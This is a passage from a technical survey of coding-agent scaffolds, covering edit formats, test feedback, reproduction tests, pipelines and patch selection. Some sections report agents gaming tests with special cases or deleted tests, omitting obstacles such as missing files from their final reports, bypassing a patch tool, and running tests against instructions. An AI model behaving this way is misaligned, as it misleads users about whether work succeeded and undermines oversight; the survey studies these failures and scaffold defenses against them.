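| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
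| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |

Wrong line numbers explain little of this gap, because the scoring used line numbers only when an edit could not be placed without them. Removing the numbers from the diffs lowered GPT-4.1's score to 69%. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the numbers help models keep a diff in order, and that search-and-replace does well because each edit stands alone. The models already had the correct new code, so the test measures only how well they write each format.

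### The jump from 6.7% to 68.3%

Many articles about scaffolds repeat the claim that Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when only the edit format changed. The figures come from Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), a blog post by the developer of the scaffold oh-my-pi, who also wrote the benchmark. Each of the 180 tasks uses a file from React, a JavaScript library, with a small bug added, such as a reversed condition or a missing early return. The agent receives a plain description of the bug, often with the name of the function, and succeeds if the file matches the original after formatting. Each task was run three times.

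Secondary accounts describe the result differently. MPT Solutions' *The Model Doesn't Matter. The Harness Does* refers only to "coding benchmarks", and Inventive HQ calls the figure an edit success rate, although it measures completed tasks. AI Paper Delta's *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed* discusses the post in terms of SWE-bench, which Bölük did not use. Sharma (2026), in *The oh-my-pi Hype*, attributes the figure to another model, Grok 4 Fast.

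Grok Code Fast 1 got the lower score with Codex-style patches, a format that OpenAI trains its own models to write, and the 68.3% with line hashes. Bölük found the patch format the worst for nearly every model; 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. The post says that hashes matched or beat string replacement, the usual alternative, for most models, but it doesn't give Grok Code Fast 1's score with string replacement. The tenfold increase mainly shows how poorly a model can do with an unfamiliar format.

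In a small retest, nwyin found no advantage for line hashes over string replacement. Three models each attempted 60 similar tasks, divided equally between Python, TypeScript and Rust. The models succeeded in 143 of 180 attempts with string replacement and 136 with line hashes. Most of the difference came from Python, where all three models did worse with hashes. Bölük's benchmark also gave the agent error reports from a language server, according to nwyin, so its results may partly reflect the combination of format and feedback. Each model tried each task only once with each format, so the retest can't show which format is better.

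### From edit success to resolve rate

When edits succeed more often, the share of tasks solved usually rises by much less. In *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the main agent described each change in ordinary language and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the edit. A second helper returned only the relevant parts of each file the agent asked to read. The table gives the changes on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points, from a baseline that used exact string replacement. GPT-5 was tested on 500 tasks and each of the other models on 100.

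| Main model | Edit success | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4% → 96.9% (+3.5) | 69.9% → 72.0% (+2.1) |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% → 93.9% (+18.3) | 56.7% → 59.4% (+2.7) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% → 94.8% (+12.8) | 58.8% → 62.9% (+4.1) |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% → 95.9% (+16.3) | 63.3% → 64.9% (+1.6) |

The reading helper may have contributed to these gains. A cleaner comparison kept GPT-5 and the rest of the scaffold fixed and changed only the model that wrote the edits. Edit success was 68.6% with the small Qwen3-8B and 96.9% with GPT-5-mini, but the resolve rate differed by only 3.5 points. Fewer failed edits also reduced the main agent's costs from $231.70 to $179.60.

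An agent can usually recover from a failed edit by trying again. If each try had an independent 76% chance of success, three tries would all fail only 1.4% of the time. In practice, failed edits tend to follow one another, as Yang and colleagues saw with SWE-agent, but most still only add turns rather than make the agent fail the task. The agent can also fail because an edit that was applied correctly contained the wrong fix.

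Changing how a model edits files helps more when the model often fails to produce any patch. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents read and edit code by name, such as `durations.py::parse_duration`, instead of by matching text. On SWE-bench Verified, three of the stronger models made 76% to 88% fewer editing errors, but the share of tasks they resolved rose by only 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points. The much weaker GPT-5-nano went from resolving 19.6% of tasks to 40.4%, as its empty patches fell from 233 to 36. It made more editing errors than before because it got far enough to attempt more edits.

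Much of the benefit came from the new reading tool. Removing it lowered GPT-5-mini's resolve rate by 5.2 points, while removing the new editing tool lowered the rate by 1.4 points and raised the model's cost by 38.7%.

### Models trained on one format

Training a model on an edit format makes it more likely to use that format, even when the scaffold expects another. When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a unified diff without describing the format, more than half of its answers used V4A, a format OpenAI had trained it to write. Its score rose from 34% to 76% when the prompt described the unified diff format.

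OpenAI now builds this preference into its tools. Developers who use its patch tool don't have to supply a schema, because the model can already write the request. OpenAI strongly recommends using its exact implementation with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it trained on that patch format. In oh-my-opencode, OpenAI models keep their usual patches instead of using the hash-editing tool.

Practice with an editing tool may matter as much as practice with the task. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) trained agents to find functions and use string replacement to write a plan for the fix as a comment in the code. When the training examples instead had the agent put the same plan in its final message, performance on SWE-bench fell sharply.

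A model trained to use a patch tool can still edit files in other ways. In *Agent IDE*, a note on a change to Codex's prompt, jif-oai estimated that 22% of file edits in three test scenarios had bypassed the patch tool, for example by running a Python script. The revised prompt instructed the model to use the patch tool instead.

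## Feedback from checks and tests

An edit can be applied exactly as the model wrote it and still be wrong. In turn 4 of the duration example, the edit fixed the reported case but broke another, and the agent discovered this only because it ran the tests in turn 5. A scaffold can run several kinds of checks after an edit, and they differ greatly in the resources they need and the errors they catch.

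### Six checks, from cheap to expensive

The table lists the checks in rough order of cost, with an error that each could catch in the duration library.

| Check | What the scaffold runs | What it returns to the model | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and lint | A parser and linter on the edited file | The line and rule for each new problem | `pars` typed instead of `pairs` |
| Types | A type checker on the project | New errors, with file and line | A function that returns text where its callers expect a number |
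| One test | The test for the changed behavior | The failed assertion and its values | 60 instead of 90 for "1h30m" |
| Full suite | Every test in the project | The first few failures in detail, and the names of the rest | No error for "abc" |
| The program itself | A command, or a page in a browser | The output, error messages or a screenshot | A page that shows 90 minutes as "90 hours" |
| Review | A second model that reads the patch and the task | A short list of objections | A fix that handles "1h30m" and nothing else |

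*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) separates deterministic checks, such as linters, type checkers and tests, from review by a model. Deterministic checks are cheap enough to run on every change. Review by a model is slower, costs more and can give different answers about the same patch, but it can catch problems that no fixed rule describes. Böckeler also recommends writing lint messages for the model, with instructions for fixing the problem. In the duration library, "do not return 0 for invalid text; raise ValueError(text)" would be more useful than the name of a rule.

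An old project may already have hundreds of lint warnings, so it helps to show the agent only the ones its edit introduced. The linter's benefit in the SWE-agent experiments was small enough that it could be due to chance. Lint rules can also lead an agent to damage working code. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a correct test for a bug in Express, a JavaScript web framework. The agent then revised the test to satisfy the project's lint rules, and the new version no longer triggered the bug.

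A single test gives quick feedback on the change itself, while the full suite also checks whether the change broke anything else but can take many minutes. A common compromise is to run the existing tests for the affected code. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find and run these tests. The agents ran all of them correctly in 52.0% of tasks, missed some or all in 34.5%, and could not work out how to run the project in the remaining 13.5%. Giving an agent the correct list of tests and the command to run them raised its success rate by only 1.5 to 6 points, depending on the kind of task.

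Slower checks don't have to run after every edit. Gorinova and colleagues describe their own system, NS2, which applies strict lint rules and a minimum level of test coverage during each change. It runs other checks daily, such as agents' reviews of the project's architecture.

### Shortening a test log

Most of a typical test log describes tests that passed. In turn 5 of the duration example, the log accounts for most of the 1,500 tokens that the turn added. If the scaffold kept only the first few lines, the model would receive this:

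```
collected 24 items
tests/test_durations.py .....F..................
[output cut]
```

The `F` shows that one test failed, but not which one or why, so the model has to run the tests again. A better version leaves out the passing tests and any warnings:

```
1 failed, 23 passed
FAILED tests/test_durations.py::test_rejects_nonsense
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
>       parse_duration("abc")
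E       Failed: DID NOT RAISE ValueError
tests/test_durations.py:31
Full log: /tmp/pytest.log
```

This takes fewer than 100 tokens, includes the input, the expected error and the location, and removes about 1,400 tokens from each of the three later inputs. When many tests fail together, they often share a cause, so the scaffold can show one or two failures in full and list the others by name. Li and colleagues found that running existing tests raised the cost of an attempt, partly because of long lists of test results.

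The scaffold should also return the test command's exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. If the agent itself shortens the log with a command such as `pytest | tail -n 5`, it normally gets the exit code of `tail` instead. This problem hid the outdated test commands in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues.

### The repair loop

A repair loop uses the result of a check to guide the next edit:

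1. The model edits the code.
2. The scaffold runs a check.
3. If the check passes, the loop ends.
4. If the check fails, the scaffold returns the error and the model tries again, up to a limit.

According to Rombaut, Aider automatically lints and tests the code after the model's edits and sends any errors back to the model until both checks pass or it reaches a retry limit. The limit ends the loop when the model can't fix the error or the check itself is wrong. In most other scaffolds, the model decides when to run tests and when to stop.

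*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter loop with two agents. One writes a test without seeing any attempted fix, and the other repairs the code but can't change the test. For each check, the scaffold starts from a clean copy of the original repository and adds the current patch and the test, so leftover files can't affect the result. A pass ends the attempt. After a failure, the repair agent can revise its patch up to five times, or submit it anyway if the test appears to be wrong.

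A bug in Django, a Python web framework, shows how it can help to have different agents write the patch and the test. The fix had to raise an error if the argument `real_apps` had the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true, so it skipped the check for an empty list, which Python treats as false. The other agent's test exposed this, and the repair agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`. If one agent had written both the patch and the test, it could easily have forgotten empty lists in both.

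### Tests that reproduce the bug

The loop in ExecCritic depends on a reproduction test, which must fail on the reported bug and pass after a correct fix. To write one, an agent reads the issue, finds out how the project organizes its tests, and turns the report into an input and an expected result:

```
def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 90
```

The scaffold first runs the test on the unchanged code, where it should fail because 60 is not equal to 90. A misspelled import would also make it fail, but for a reason unrelated to the bug. ExecCritic therefore rejects tests that fail because of such errors and gives the agent up to five attempts to write a valid one. Prometheus also checks whether the agent has reproduced the bug, and its scaffold uses the result to choose the next stage of work.

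AssertFlip, a tool for writing reproduction tests, first writes a test that passes on the buggy code by expecting the incorrect result, then inverts the assertion. The initial pass confirms that the imports and setup work. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) compared AssertFlip with OpenHands, using GPT-5-mini in both. AssertFlip had a lower share of faulty tests, at 17.1% compared with 39.2% for OpenHands. But it produced far fewer tests and reproduced only 45.5% of the bugs, while OpenHands reproduced 62.4%.

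A reproduction test that fails before the fix may still be wrong. Kusama and colleagues asked agents to write reproduction tests for 340 issues in eight programming languages, then ran the tests before and after the developers' fix. The table shows how many issues passed each stage.

| Result | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test fails on the buggy code | 89.1% | 84.1% |
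| At least one test fails on the buggy code and passes after the fix | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| The same, and no test fails after the fix | 65.3% | 56.5% |

A scaffold that only checked for an initial failure would therefore have accepted faulty tests for about a quarter of all issues. Results also varied by language, with Claude Code succeeding on 82.5% of Python issues but only 52.5% of C++ issues.

Some of these tests had the wrong setup. An issue in Day.js, a JavaScript date library, gave an input date and the expected result, but the bug appeared only when the current time had a particular value and certain plugins were enabled. Other tests were too strict. For an issue in Jackson Databind, a Java library, the agent reused a helper function that checked for a particular error message, although the issue did not require that message.

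Filippelli and colleagues sorted 435 faulty tests by cause. With GPT-5-mini, 47% of the faulty tests used the wrong input, expected the wrong result or otherwise missed the behavior in the issue. The rest had mechanical problems, such as a broken environment or a misused library function. They then added a one-sentence hint to 11 issues, for example to check that the assertions covered every valid file format. The hints led to a correct test in 7 cases, including all three where the original assertion had been wrong. But they wrote each hint after seeing how the first test had failed, so an agent working alone would not have had the same help.

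Even a valid reproduction test may cover only part of the issue. Li and colleagues compared agents' tests with the benchmark's hidden tests and found that 20.5% of the agents' tests fully reproduced the issue, 55.5% missed some cases, and 12.5% did not reproduce it at all. In the remaining 11.5%, the agent could not run the project.

### More tests, fewer tests and no execution

Models differ greatly in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined six models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. The files often served to inspect the program more than to test it. For every assertion, they contained about five statements that printed a value.

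Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files, with these results on 500 tasks:

| Model | Instruction | Tasks resolved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

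The largest change was 2.6 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 tasks and no longer solved 27 others. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so the experiment doesn't prove that the tests were useless. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests and short pieces of code.

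Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) went further in *To Run or Not to Run*. They told agents not to run tests or project scripts, and they left the projects' dependencies uninstalled. They used 100 tasks from each of SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Lite: no execution | Lite: unrestricted | Verified: no execution | Verified: unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 64% | 64% | 67% |
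| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 74% | 73% | 73% | 75% |

The average difference was 1.25 points. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long, though Codex saved much less. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite the instruction not to, so Lin and colleagues repeated its Verified tasks with the test commands blocked. It then resolved 63%, four points less than with unrestricted execution.

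Execution had little opportunity to help on many of these tasks. When the agents solved a task, they nearly always edited the right file with or without execution, and they made only one edit in more than half of all attempts. On tasks the agents failed both with and without execution, their own tests had often passed. When the agents ran tests after an edit on these tasks, at least one run passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex.

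With only 100 tasks in each comparison, the experiment could not rule out an effect of several points. The tasks also came from well-known Python projects that the models had probably seen in training, and unfamiliar code may be harder to fix without running it.

Lin and colleagues also tried telling agents to run tests only once. This instruction appeared to help OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which resolved 14% of the Lite tasks with it and 6% without it. The agent still tried to run tests about 13 times per task, slightly more often than without the instruction. A reduction in test output therefore can't explain the gain, although Lin and colleagues suggest that this output had been filling the model's 65,000-token context window.

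Feedback matters more when an agent can't check its own answer. In *SWE-Test* (2026), agents search for an input that makes a program reach a particular branch of its code. They succeeded in about 36% of trials when a separate program checked their attempts and reported the results, and in about 19% without this feedback. With feedback, they reached the right function more often (75.2% of trials, compared with 62.6%) and were more likely to succeed once they had reached it (48.4%, compared with 30.8%).

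### How much a correct test helps

Tao and colleagues tested the quality of the feedback directly. They changed only the source of the test and kept the same repair agent, which was based on the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A test counts as valid here if it fails on the buggy code and passes after the developers' fix.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
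| No test | | 61.2% |
| The same model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The same model, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 100% | 69.4% |

The untrained model's tests did more harm than good. A test that is too easy does little damage in this design, because the first patch passes and the scaffold submits it unchanged. A test that expects the wrong behavior can reject a correct patch and cause the agent to break it. About 306 of the 500 first patches were already correct, so many patches were exposed to this risk.

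Stronger models also benefited. GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests raised its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. Pro tasks have a median of three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one for Verified tasks, so Tao and colleagues suggest that a single test covers less of a Pro task.

Training both Qwen agents raised the resolve rate to 72.6%. This used more computation than a single attempt, and Tao and colleagues did not compare it with other methods that use the same amount. The test writer, trained only on Python, produced valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks but only 2.4% of Java tasks.

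Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave agents the hidden fail-to-pass tests at the start, with their source code and the command to run them. Success rates rose by 42 to 46 percentage points, from baseline averages that ranged between 13% and 28% depending on the kind of task. Replacing the test code with a plain-language description reduced the gain by only about 4 points, so the tests seem to help mainly by making the requirements clear. Tao and colleagues' agents had less room to improve, and the test was used only after they had written a patch.

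Tests written by a stronger model also raised a weaker model's success rate by 19 to 28 points. The gain was at most 4 points when the weaker model first wrote the tests itself.

The experiments are consistent with one another if a test's value depends on whether it gives the model new information. A model that misunderstands an issue is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding, so asking it for more tests changes little. A correct test from another source can reveal the mistake. Running the agent's own test can still catch coding slips, but those caused few of the failures that remained in these experiments. This reasoning applies to feedback during one attempt, but scaffolds can also use tests to choose among several finished patches.

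### Patches that pass but are still wrong

Tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include. The final patch in the duration example passes all 24 tests, yet it returns 90 for "1h banana 30m", because the function collects the two durations and ignores the text between them. The SWE-bench audits described earlier found the same weakness in benchmark tests.

Mutation testing can find weak tests by introducing small faults into the code and counting how many the tests catch. If a mutation changes 60 minutes per hour to 61 and every test still passes, the suite has a gap. NS2 uses mutation testing as one of its slower checks.

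A project's maintainers may reject a patch that behaves correctly because, for example, it duplicates an existing function, ignores the project's conventions or puts the change in the wrong part of the program. Whitfill and colleagues, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, found that maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. FrontierCode 2.0 is intended to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a patch, and the best score described earlier was below 50%. Reviews by a second model can catch some of these problems, but they are less reliable than tests when a requirement has a definite right answer.

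### Special cases and altered tests

An agent can also make a test pass without fixing the bug. In the duration library, it could add a line that returns 90 whenever the text is exactly "1h30m", or delete the test for "abc". This is called test gaming, and a repair loop can encourage it because the loop stops once the tests pass.

Studies disagree on how common test gaming is. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both the fix and its tests, reports that agents often submitted code that gamed the tests. The code passed when the benchmark ran it, but an analysis of the source revealed the flaws. No model fully completed more than 14% of the tasks. Li and colleagues found no gaming among the patches from agents that had received the hidden tests. They inspected 50 patches themselves and had GPT-5 classify the rest, so they could have missed subtle cases.

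Li and colleagues' agents received correct tests, which often made the task much easier, while the agents in SWE-Cycle had to write their own tests and usually failed the full task. An agent that can't find a real solution has more reason to game a test. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of how often current models game tests in ordinary projects.

A scaffold can prevent some forms of gaming. ExecCritic doesn't let the repair agent change the test, and SWE-bench applies each patch in a clean container before running its hidden tests. Neither measure prevents the agent from writing special cases into the program code, and detecting those takes a code review or tests with additional inputs. In ordinary work, an agent may have good reasons to edit tests, for example when the user asks for different behavior. The scaffold can then list every changed or deleted test for a person to review.

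### Reporting what went wrong

An agent can write an honest patch and still mislead the user in its closing message. If a missing package prevented the tests from running, a message that says only "fixed the bug" leaves the user to assume the tests passed. Such environment errors are common. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 15% to 34% of the test runs that Claude Code and Codex made after their first edits ended in them.

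OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A scaffold can also keep its own record of each command and exit code, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's account. ExecCritic records environment errors separately from passes and failures, which keeps a test that never ran from counting as evidence that the patch works.

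## Fixed pipelines, open loops and repeated attempts

In the duration example, the model chose every step. It ran the tests after its first edit and edited the function again when one failed. A scaffold can instead hard-code some of these steps. It can also attempt the same task several times and submit the patch that looks best.

### Who chooses the next step

| Scaffold | What the scaffold's code decides | What the model decides |
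|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Every stage and its order | The content of each reply |
| AutoCodeRover | The order of the phases | Which searches to run in the search phase |
| Prometheus | The possible moves between jobs, and the tools for each job | The actions within a job |
| Open loop, such as SWE-agent or Codex CLI | Limits on turns or spending | Every action, and when to stop |

Agentless consists of ten scripts that pass results to one another through files on disk. Each model call is a single question and answer, with no conversation history. AutoCodeRover has up to four phases. It can start by reproducing the bug and using test runs to score the methods in the code, and then it searches the code and writes a patch. According to Rombaut, the model has eight tools in the search phase, none of which can change a file.

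Prometheus uses a state graph, in which each node is a job and each arrow is a permitted move to another job. Some arrows have conditions, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug. The node that edits code has five file tools, while the node that verifies the fix can only run commands. When the graph loops back for another try, the scaffold clears the old messages of the nodes involved. A step limit guarantees that the loop ends.

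A fixed order rules out several kinds of failure. The agent can't submit a patch before checking it or browse the repository aimlessly for 40 turns. In Agentless, the model also can't run a destructive command, because it never runs commands. Each stage saves its results, so a developer can resume an interrupted run or process many tasks in parallel.

The drawback is that the agent can't go back when a later stage reveals an earlier mistake. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless can't revise its diagnosis, patches or tests when every patch fails validation. In the duration example, Agentless would discard the first edit for breaking the "abc" test and could succeed only if another of its patches happened to handle both cases. In *SWE-Search*, Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) loosened a similar restriction in Moatless Tools. Its planning step could originally lead only to an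 edit, and they let it lead to any other kind of action, because an agent may realize halfway through an edit that it needs another search.

Rigid rules can also suit one model and fail with another. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini in a Terminal-Bench scaffold developed with Claude Opus 4.6. To finish, the model had to call a completion tool, read a checklist and call the tool again. GPT-5.4-mini often answered the checklist with "DONE" and no tool call, so the loop kept running. Of 89 attempts, 66 ran out of time, including 21 that had already solved the task.

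### Agentless from bug report to patch

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, describe the original version, which works as follows:

1. Narrow the repository down to places to edit, and sample this last narrowing step four times to get four sets of locations.
2. For each set, generate the model's most likely patch and nine random variations, for a total of 40.
3. Generate 40 reproduction tests, discard those that don't show the bug on the original code, and keep the most common of the rest.
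4. Run the project's existing tests on every patch, leaving out tests that the model expects a correct fix to change, and keep the patches with the fewest failures.
5. Run the reproduction test on the remaining patches and keep those that pass. If none passes, ignore this test.
6. Remove comments and formatting differences, group identical patches, and submit one from the largest group.

Suppose 22 of the 40 patches for the duration library return 0 for "abc". Step 4 removes them. If 12 of the remaining 18 return 90 for "1h30m", step 5 keeps those 12. If 7 of the 12 are identical after cleaning, step 6 submits that version.

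### The 2024 case for pipelines

When Xia and colleagues published Agentless, most researchers were building open loops with more and more tools. Xia and colleagues argued that the models of the time were not ready to choose their own actions. Models misused complicated tools, chose poor actions from a very large set, and were bad at recognizing misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil everything after it. An attempt of 30 or 40 turns was also hard to debug.

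With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 a task, while SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless had the advantage of choosing among 40 patches, but it still resolved 26.7% with only four, one for each set of locations. No other open-source system did better at the time, but several commercial agents did, and the best resolved 43.0%. Those agents did particularly well compared with Agentless when the issue contained no clue about where the bug was. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

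That advantage has since disappeared. In the *ContextBench* comparison described earlier, Agentless came last of the five scaffolds, though the three open loops led it by only two to four points. Prometheus, with its state graph, came first, so the results don't show that more freedom is always better. Direct comparisons with models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, are scarce. The SWE-bench team now compares models in an open loop, and Xia's later system, Live-SWE-agent, also uses an open loop.

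Pipelines remain useful for training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of Agentless, with a shorter localization stage, to train and evaluate a model. Because the scaffold handles the sequence of steps, training can focus on writing correct patches.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

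1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 40% and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But the scaffold can submit only one patch. If it picks one of the five at random, its chance of success is still 40%, even after running five attempts. Researchers call the share of tasks with at least one correct patch "coverage", which equals the resolve rate that perfect selection would achieve.

Real attempts at one task are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others and a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose that half of the tasks have a 70% chance of success per attempt and the other half have 10%. The average is still 40%, but at least one of five attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time on the easy tasks and 41% of the time on the hard ones, so coverage is 70%. At the extreme, if the agent always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't increase coverage.

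The best-known measurement of repeated attempts comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024). According to *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025), a single attempt with DeepSeek-Coder solved 15.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and at least one of 250 attempts solved 56%. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed on every task, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%.

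Correlation between attempts also weakens voting. A majority vote works when correct patches resemble one another and wrong ones differ, but *EGSS* (2026) describes a case where several attempts produce the same plausible but wrong fix. For example, many patches for the duration library might omit the check for "abc", and the vote would then select one of them.

### Retries, branches and tree search

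The simplest method is to start every attempt from the original repository, with no information from the other attempts. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can use a different model for each new attempt, which should make the attempts less alike. In SWE-agent, each attempt is a complete open loop, so the agent can still react to test failures, and a reviewer model picks the best result at the end. If a reliable test could confirm each success, the scaffold could stop at the first correct patch. With up to five independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, it would then need an average of 2.3 attempts instead of five.

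Starting again repeats work that may have been fine, such as finding the right file. DARS-Agent, which Aggarwal and colleagues built on SWE-agent, instead continues from an earlier decision. After running one attempt to the end, it returns to the earliest point where the agent created a file, added to one, edited one or submitted its patch. Given what happened after its original choice, the model proposes three alternatives, then judges them and picks one. The agent continues from that action to a new patch. Limits on the number of branches keep the tree of attempts from growing exponentially.

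DARS-Agent restores the files at a branch point by resetting its container and repeating every action from the start of the task. Returning to turn 30 therefore means running about 30 commands again. Repeating them needs no new model calls, but it can take a long time if they include slow test runs.

Showing the model what went wrong in an earlier attempt may matter more than branching. On 20 tasks, DARS-Agent found a correct patch for 10 when the model saw the whole earlier attempt and for 5 when it saw only the next five steps, though 20 tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

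Moatless Tools offers Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each node in the tree is a state of the work, and the scaffold repeats four steps:

1. Select a promising node.
2. Have the model take a new action from it.
3. Have a model, which may be a different one, score the result between −100 and 100.
4. Pass the score back up the tree to update every earlier node on that path.

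The version that Antoniades and colleagues describe selects the node with the highest value of this formula:

V + C√(ln N / n) + αe^(−β(d − 1)) − γ√d

V is the estimated value of the action leading to the node, n is the number of times the search has tried that action, N is the number of visits to the node before it, and d is the depth in the tree. The second term favors actions the search has rarely tried. The last two terms encourage variety near the start of a task and discourage very deep searches. C, α, β and γ are constants.

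Suppose the search has visited a node 10 times, trying edit A eight times with an average score of 60 and edit B twice with an average of 40. With C = 50, and leaving out the depth terms, A gets 60 + 50√(2.30/8) = 87 and B gets 40 + 50√(2.30/2) = 94. The search therefore tries B, even though its average is lower. If this attempt scores −20, B's average falls to 20 and its total to 65, and the search goes back to A.

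The scoring model also writes an explanation, which the agent can use when it tries another action from the same point. At the end, several model instances argue for or against the finished patches, and a judge chooses one.

Moatless Tools can restore a branch without repeating any commands, because it tracks changes to files in memory and gives each new node a copy of its parent's version. This is much faster than DARS-Agent's method, but it doesn't restore other effects of a command, such as an installed package or a changed database.

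Antoniades and colleagues report that tree search raised resolve rates on SWE-bench Lite by an average of 23% in relative terms across five models. Aggarwal and colleagues list an increase from 25.7% to 31.0% for GPT-4o, with coverage of 34.0%, at about 14 times the cost of a single attempt.

The search depends on a model's scores for unfinished work, and accurate scores are hard to produce. *SWE-Replay* (2026) criticizes these scores as overconfident and poorly calibrated, and reuses parts of earlier attempts without relying on the scores. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) keeps the scoring but trains a model to do it. During an attempt, the model compares possible actions and drops weak branches before they use many tool calls.

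### Choosing among finished patches

Four experiments show how much the choice of patch matters. Xia and colleagues added one kind of test at a time to majority voting. Aggarwal and colleagues gave different judge models the same patches and the output of test runs. *SWE-World* (2026) compared its own trained judge, which predicts a test report without running the tests, with two older trained judges. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compared tests, similarity to another patch, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a patch.

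| Patches | Method of selection | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 from GPT-4o in Agentless (SWE-bench Lite) | Majority vote | 25.7% |
| | Vote and existing tests | 27.0% |
| | Vote, existing tests and a reproduction test | 32.0% |
| About 10 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DARS-Agent (SWE-bench Lite) | Judge with 7 billion parameters | 35.7% |
| | The same judge after training | 38.7% |
| | DeepSeek R1 as judge | 47.0% |
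| 8 from a 32-billion-parameter model (SWE-bench Verified) | R2E-Gym's trained judge | 59.4% |
| | OpenHands's trained judge | 59.6% |
| | SWE-World's trained judge | 68.2% |
| 16 from Qwen3-Coder-30B (SWE-bench Verified) | Generated tests | 49.0% |
| | Similarity to another patch | 49.6% |
| | Rubrics | 54.2% |

Even the best selection method missed many correct patches. With perfect selection, Agentless would have resolved 42.0% and DARS-Agent 55%. A single attempt with DARS-Agent's underlying scaffold resolved 32.7%. Selecting patches with R1 therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible gain over a single attempt, while selecting with the untrained small judge achieved about an eighth.

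Agentless gained most from its reproduction tests, although they were often wrong. It produced a test that seemed to show the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of these tests passed with the developers' fix. A bad test often does no harm, because every patch may fail it, in which case Agentless ignores it. Generating the tests cost about $0.25 a task, more than a third of the total cost.

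Generating more candidate patches helps only if the judge can tell good patches from bad ones. Agentless stopped improving at about 40 patches, because a few more could rarely change the result of the vote. With the R2E-Gym judge, the resolve rate leveled off at about five attempts, and with the OpenHands judge it fluctuated after three. With SWE-World's judge, it rose steadily from 55.0% for one attempt to 68.2% for eight. *SWE-World* attributes this to the predicted test report, which makes the judge reason through what each patch would do.

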